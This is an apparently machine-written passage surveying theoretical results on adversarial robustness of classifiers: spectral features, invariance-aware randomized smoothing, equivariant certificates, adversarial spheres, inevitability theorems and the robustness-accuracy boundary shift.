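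Four points on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, with T = 2, give a graph with two separate links. Its λ₂ is 0, and the features are ½, ½, −½ and −½. Moving every point by up to 0.5 cannot create or remove a link, so the features cannot change. If the second pair is at 4 and 5 instead, an attacker can move the middle points to 1.5 and 3.5, which links them and changes the features to 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65. The signs still separate the pairs, but the middle points have lost almost half their margin.

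The guarantee compares the graph with a looser one, with threshold T + 2ε, and a stricter one, with threshold T − 2ε, because two points that each move by ε can change their distance by 2ε. If no point moves more than ε, the list of features changes by an ℓ2 length of at most

2√2 · √( (λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻) )

apart from a possible flip of every sign. The plus and minus signs mark eigenvalues of the looser and stricter graphs. In the first example the bound is 0. In the second, λ₂⁺ is 0.59 and λ₃⁻ is 2, so the bound is 1.53. Two lists of length 1 can never differ by more than 1.41 once their signs match, so here the guarantee is empty, although the attack above changed the features by only 0.39.

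Even a small bound allows some failures. With n points, a feature's value at each point is typically of size 1/√n, so a total change of 0.1 can reduce the feature to zero at 1% of the points.

Garg and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. Suppose some feature, however constructed, changes by at most δ when points move by up to ε. Then the spectral feature with threshold 2ε/3 changes by at most

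δ · √( 8(d + 1) / (λ₃ − λ₂) )

when points move by up to ε/6. Here d is the largest number of links at any point when the threshold is ε, and the eigenvalues come from the graph with threshold ε/3. For two separate groups of equal size, with every pair inside a group linked at both thresholds, the factor is √8, or about 2.8. If the spectral feature is fragile on such data, no other feature can be much better against perturbations six times as large.

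This lower bound is hard to use on real images. To rule out robustness to perturbations of ℓ2 length 1, the graph needs links between images less than a third of a unit apart. Garg and colleagues used a distance threshold of 9 in their MNIST test. If no image has a neighbour in the graph, λ₃ − λ₂ is zero and the bound is infinite. Garg and colleagues describe the bound as mainly of theoretical interest, since a useful graph would often require an extremely large dataset.

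For the MNIST test, Garg and colleagues built a graph on 10,000 training and 1,000 test images and trained a linear classifier using 20 eigenvectors as features. When the graph linked every pair of images, with weights that shrink with distance, the classifier did better than an adversarially trained network against large enough perturbations. But they built those perturbations against the network and transferred them to the spectral classifier, because computing gradients through the eigenvectors would have taken too long. Transferred perturbations are usually weaker than those built against the target, so the comparison favours the spectral classifier. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower its accuracy.

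They also tested whether the spectral bound predicts which data are hard to defend. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, they compared the bound with the accuracy of an adversarially trained network under perturbations of ℓ2 length 1. The correlation was 0.52 after they removed one outlier, which is some evidence of a connection but not a strong one.

### Certificates for classifiers with a known symmetry

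Randomised smoothing, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues used for road signs, gives certificates for almost any classifier. Suppose the commonest label has probability p under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If an attacker moves the input an ℓ2 distance t, the probability is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ )

because the noise around the two inputs overlaps. The label is safe as long as this exceeds ½, which holds for every t below r = σΦ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, r is 0.13. The defender estimates p by sampling, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

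*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) uses a known symmetry to extend the randomized smoothing certificate, which covers a ball around the input. If the classifier gives the same label to every rotated copy of an input, it must also give that label throughout every rotated copy of the ball. The same holds for shifts and for changes in the order of the points in a cloud. Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so a classifier with these invariances keeps them after smoothing.

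For example, shifting every point in a cloud of 1,000 by 0.01 changes the cloud by an ℓ2 length of 0.01 × √1000 = 0.32, well outside a ball of radius 0.13. A shift-invariant classifier gives the shifted cloud the same label, so the extended certificate subtracts the average movement before measuring the perturbation. If the attacker also moves individual points, only the movement left after this subtraction counts towards the 0.13 limit. For rotations, the certificate first finds the rotation that best aligns the two clouds.

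For shifts, Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that no better certificate is possible using only p and the invariance. For rotations, a better one exists, and they derive it by finding the worst rotation-invariant classifier with the same p. It can certify much larger perturbations when the noise is large compared with the object. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.8 and a cloud of ℓ2 length 0.01, it certifies changes of up to 0.73, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary smoothing. But the average length of real clouds was 10.67 for MNIST digits and 19.17 for ModelNet40 objects, and noise that strong relative to the object would ruin accuracy.

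To measure the gain, they made PointNet and DGCNN invariant by centring each point cloud, aligning it with its main axes and averaging over the possible poses. They then added random perturbations of length 0.1, rotated the result by up to 10 degrees, and counted how often they could certify a correct label. With σ = 0.1, ordinary smoothing certified almost nothing at rotations of 2 degrees or more. A 2-degree rotation moves an average MNIST cloud by about 0.37, and ordinary smoothing with their 10,000 samples cannot certify a radius above about 0.32. With the certificates that used the invariance, the number of clouds certified hardly changed with the angle. The more elaborate rotation certificate certified no additional clouds.

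The gain therefore comes almost entirely from moves along the orbit. The practical certificate still has radius r against a perturbation that changes the object's shape, as in the earlier example of a rotation-invariant rule with a tiny margin. Schuchardt and Günnemann do not claim to resolve the trade-off between invariance and robustness that Kamath and colleagues measured.

### Tasks in which the output should change

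For many tasks, a constant output would be wrong. If a network predicts a cyclist's path from drone footage, the predicted path should turn when the drone turns. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, define robustness for such cases. Let x′ be a slightly perturbed input and g a symmetry of the task. A prediction f(x) is robust if

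f(x) and g⁻¹f(gx′) differ by at most δ

for every x′ within ε of x and every g. In the drone example, the test turns the perturbed footage, predicts a path, turns the path back, and compares it with the original prediction.

This definition also changes the measure of the perturbation to the distance between x and x′ after the best possible alignment. In a graph where node 2 connects to nodes 1 and 3, swapping the names of nodes 1 and 2 removes one link from the list and adds another, so an ordinary count gives two changes. After alignment the distance is zero, because the graph is the same.

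If the network is exactly equivariant under the same group as the task, then g⁻¹f(gx′) = f(x′), and the new definition reduces to ordinary robustness. An existing certificate for an equivariant network therefore also covers every transformation in the group applied to the perturbed input. For example, a certificate that holds when an attacker changes up to a fixed number of links in a graph also holds when the nodes of the changed graph are renamed. The defender need not compute the aligned distance, which is NP-hard for graphs.

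Schuchardt and colleagues applied this to networks that predict the forces on atoms in a molecule. For movements of up to 2 femtometres, the certified change in the predicted forces was on average 2 to 13 times smaller than the networks' ordinary errors. These movements are extremely small, since an ångström, roughly the scale of an atom, is 100,000 femtometres. They present the result mainly as protection against measurement errors.

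The designer must also know the task's symmetry in advance. Rotation is a safe choice for molecules but a poor one for digits, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. Even a network designed to be equivariant can lose that property on photographs when rotating them requires interpolating between pixels.

### How a tiny error rate can put errors near every point

Geometry can also limit robustness. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. Suppose a classifier gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong. In n dimensions, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is then at most about

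Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

regardless of how the classifier works or where its errors lie.

A random point on a high-dimensional sphere almost always lies close to the equator, whichever direction we choose as north. On a unit sphere in n dimensions, each of its coordinates has a standard deviation of only 1/√n. For a given error rate, the errors are farthest from other points, on average, when they form a cap around a pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the sphere extends down to a height of about 0.10, so the average point is only about 0.10 from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only roughly doubles the average distance to an error, to 0.21.

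One network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no errors on 20 million random test points. Gilmer and colleagues still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 using PGD with every step kept on the sphere. These adversarial points lie exactly on the data manifold, so a detector that relies on adversarial points being off the manifold would miss them.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and a rule that classifies points by their distance from the centre makes none. A simpler network with quadratic units learned such a rule from 50 million points. When trained on one million, it still made no errors on random test points, but most of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were wrong and adversarial points existed.

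Garg and colleagues prove that their spectral features separate the spheres almost perfectly from a modest number of points. Random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, while any pair that includes an outer point is usually at least 1.64 apart. Linking points that are closer than a threshold just above 1.41 therefore connects the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated. Their proof covers perturbations of up to 0.0375 for these radii.

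Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replace the assumption about errors with one about how widely the images of a class are spread. Consider images with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let U be the highest density that a class reaches, where images spread evenly over all possible pixel values have density 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images to that class, a random member of the class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an image with another label, with probability at least

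1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

For an evenly spread class, U = 1, and the probability is at least 99.97% at ε = 1. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula, but the typical distance between two random images grows with the number of pixels and is about 23 for images the size of CIFAR-10's.

Alhussein, Hamza and Omar Fawzi (2018) assume instead that a generative model produces the images from random Gaussian vectors. In a Gaussian cloud of any dimension, a boundary that divides the cloud in half lies within distance 2 of at least 95% of the points. Whether moving a vector that far changes the image only slightly depends on the generative model. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) takes a similar geometric approach to networks with random weights, which differ from the trained networks used in practice.

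### Do real images meet the assumptions?

Real images are far from evenly spread over all possible pixel values. Suppose a class fills a cube with half the full side length, which still allows far more variety than photographs show. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, U is then 2³⁰⁷², and Shafahi and colleagues' formula gives no guarantee until ε exceeds about 18. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 limits a perturbation's ℓ2 length to 1.7.

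The theorem is weaker still for ℓ∞ attacks. At ε = 0.031, its formula gives a negative number even for an evenly spread class. A tighter proof could not help much, because a classifier that labels evenly spread images by whether the first pixel is above ½ withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.031 on about 94% of them.

High dimension alone does not make classifiers vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling the images' width and height doubles the ℓ2 perturbation that the best possible classifier can withstand. Since the images' ℓ2 length also doubles, the larger images are no harder to defend. Adversarially trained networks followed this pattern, while ordinary networks became more vulnerable on larger images.

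CIFAR-10 images have nearly the same number of values as 56 × 56 MNIST images (3,072 against 3,136), but the networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the variety of the images matters more than their size. Nobody knows U for real photographs, so nobody can use the theorem to calculate how much of the difference is unavoidable.

Gilmer and colleagues checked whether their sphere result carries over to MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data but lies an average distance of 6.59 from it. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. MNIST varies much more in some directions than in others, so errors can lie much farther away than on a sphere. The network's vulnerability therefore did not follow from its error rate alone, and there was room to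 improve robustness without improving accuracy, as adversarial training has done.

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues also does not apply to a classifier that can reject inputs, because it assumes that every possible image receives a label. A monitor could in principle accept only a small region around the clean data, although an attacker could still make it reject useful images. The theorem shows that adversarial images exist, but not that an attacker can find them. Huang treats these as separate questions, and Shafahi and colleagues mention that computational difficulty might provide some protection in practice.

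### How far robust training moves the ideal boundary

Even a perfectly trained robust classifier may need a different decision boundary from the most accurate classifier. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds this shift for two classes. The most accurate classifier, known as the Bayes classifier, assigns each point to the class that is more likely there. The robust, or adversarial, classifier minimises the error rate when an attacker may move every point by up to ε.

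A one-dimensional example shows how the shift arises. Suppose that near the ideal boundary at 0, the density of class 0 is proportional to 1 − 3x and that of class 1 to 1 + x. If the classifier assigns points above a to class 1, the attacker can cause errors on class-0 points above a − ε and class-1 points below a + ε. The best choice of a makes the two densities equal at those places:

1 − 3(a − ε) = 1 + (a + ε)

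so a = ε/2. If the densities had mirrored each other, the boundary would not have moved at all.

Morris and colleagues prove that within any bounded region, the two classifiers' decision regions are at most a constant times ε apart when the ideal boundary is smooth. When it has corners, the bound is a constant times √ε, which is larger for small ε. A rough calculation in the plane suggests why. Cutting off a corner of size r shortens the boundary, which reduces errors caused by the attacker by about εr. It adds only about r³ in ordinary errors, because the corner has an area of about r² and the two classes are almost equally likely there. Cutting therefore reduces the total error until r is about √ε.

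An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d + 2)), where d is the number of dimensions. For ε = 0.01 and CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, that is about 0.998, compared with 0.1 and 0.01 for the new rates. The constants in the new bounds still typically grow with dimension, in proportion to d in the smooth case, so these figures do not estimate the actual shift.

The proof applies to any classifier, unlike earlier results showing that linear classifiers could not be both accurate and robust on particular problems. It assumes that data can occur everywhere in the space and that one class becomes clearly more likely as we move away from the boundary. Images confined to a low-dimensional surface would violate the first assumption.

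Morris and colleagues extend the result to finite datasets, but the number of examples must grow at least as fast as ε to the power −1.5d. Ignoring constants, for ε = 0.1 that means at least 10¹⁵ examples when d = 10, and 10¹¹⁷⁶ when d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. The theorem therefore cannot show how much of the accuracy lost to adversarial training on real data is avoidable.
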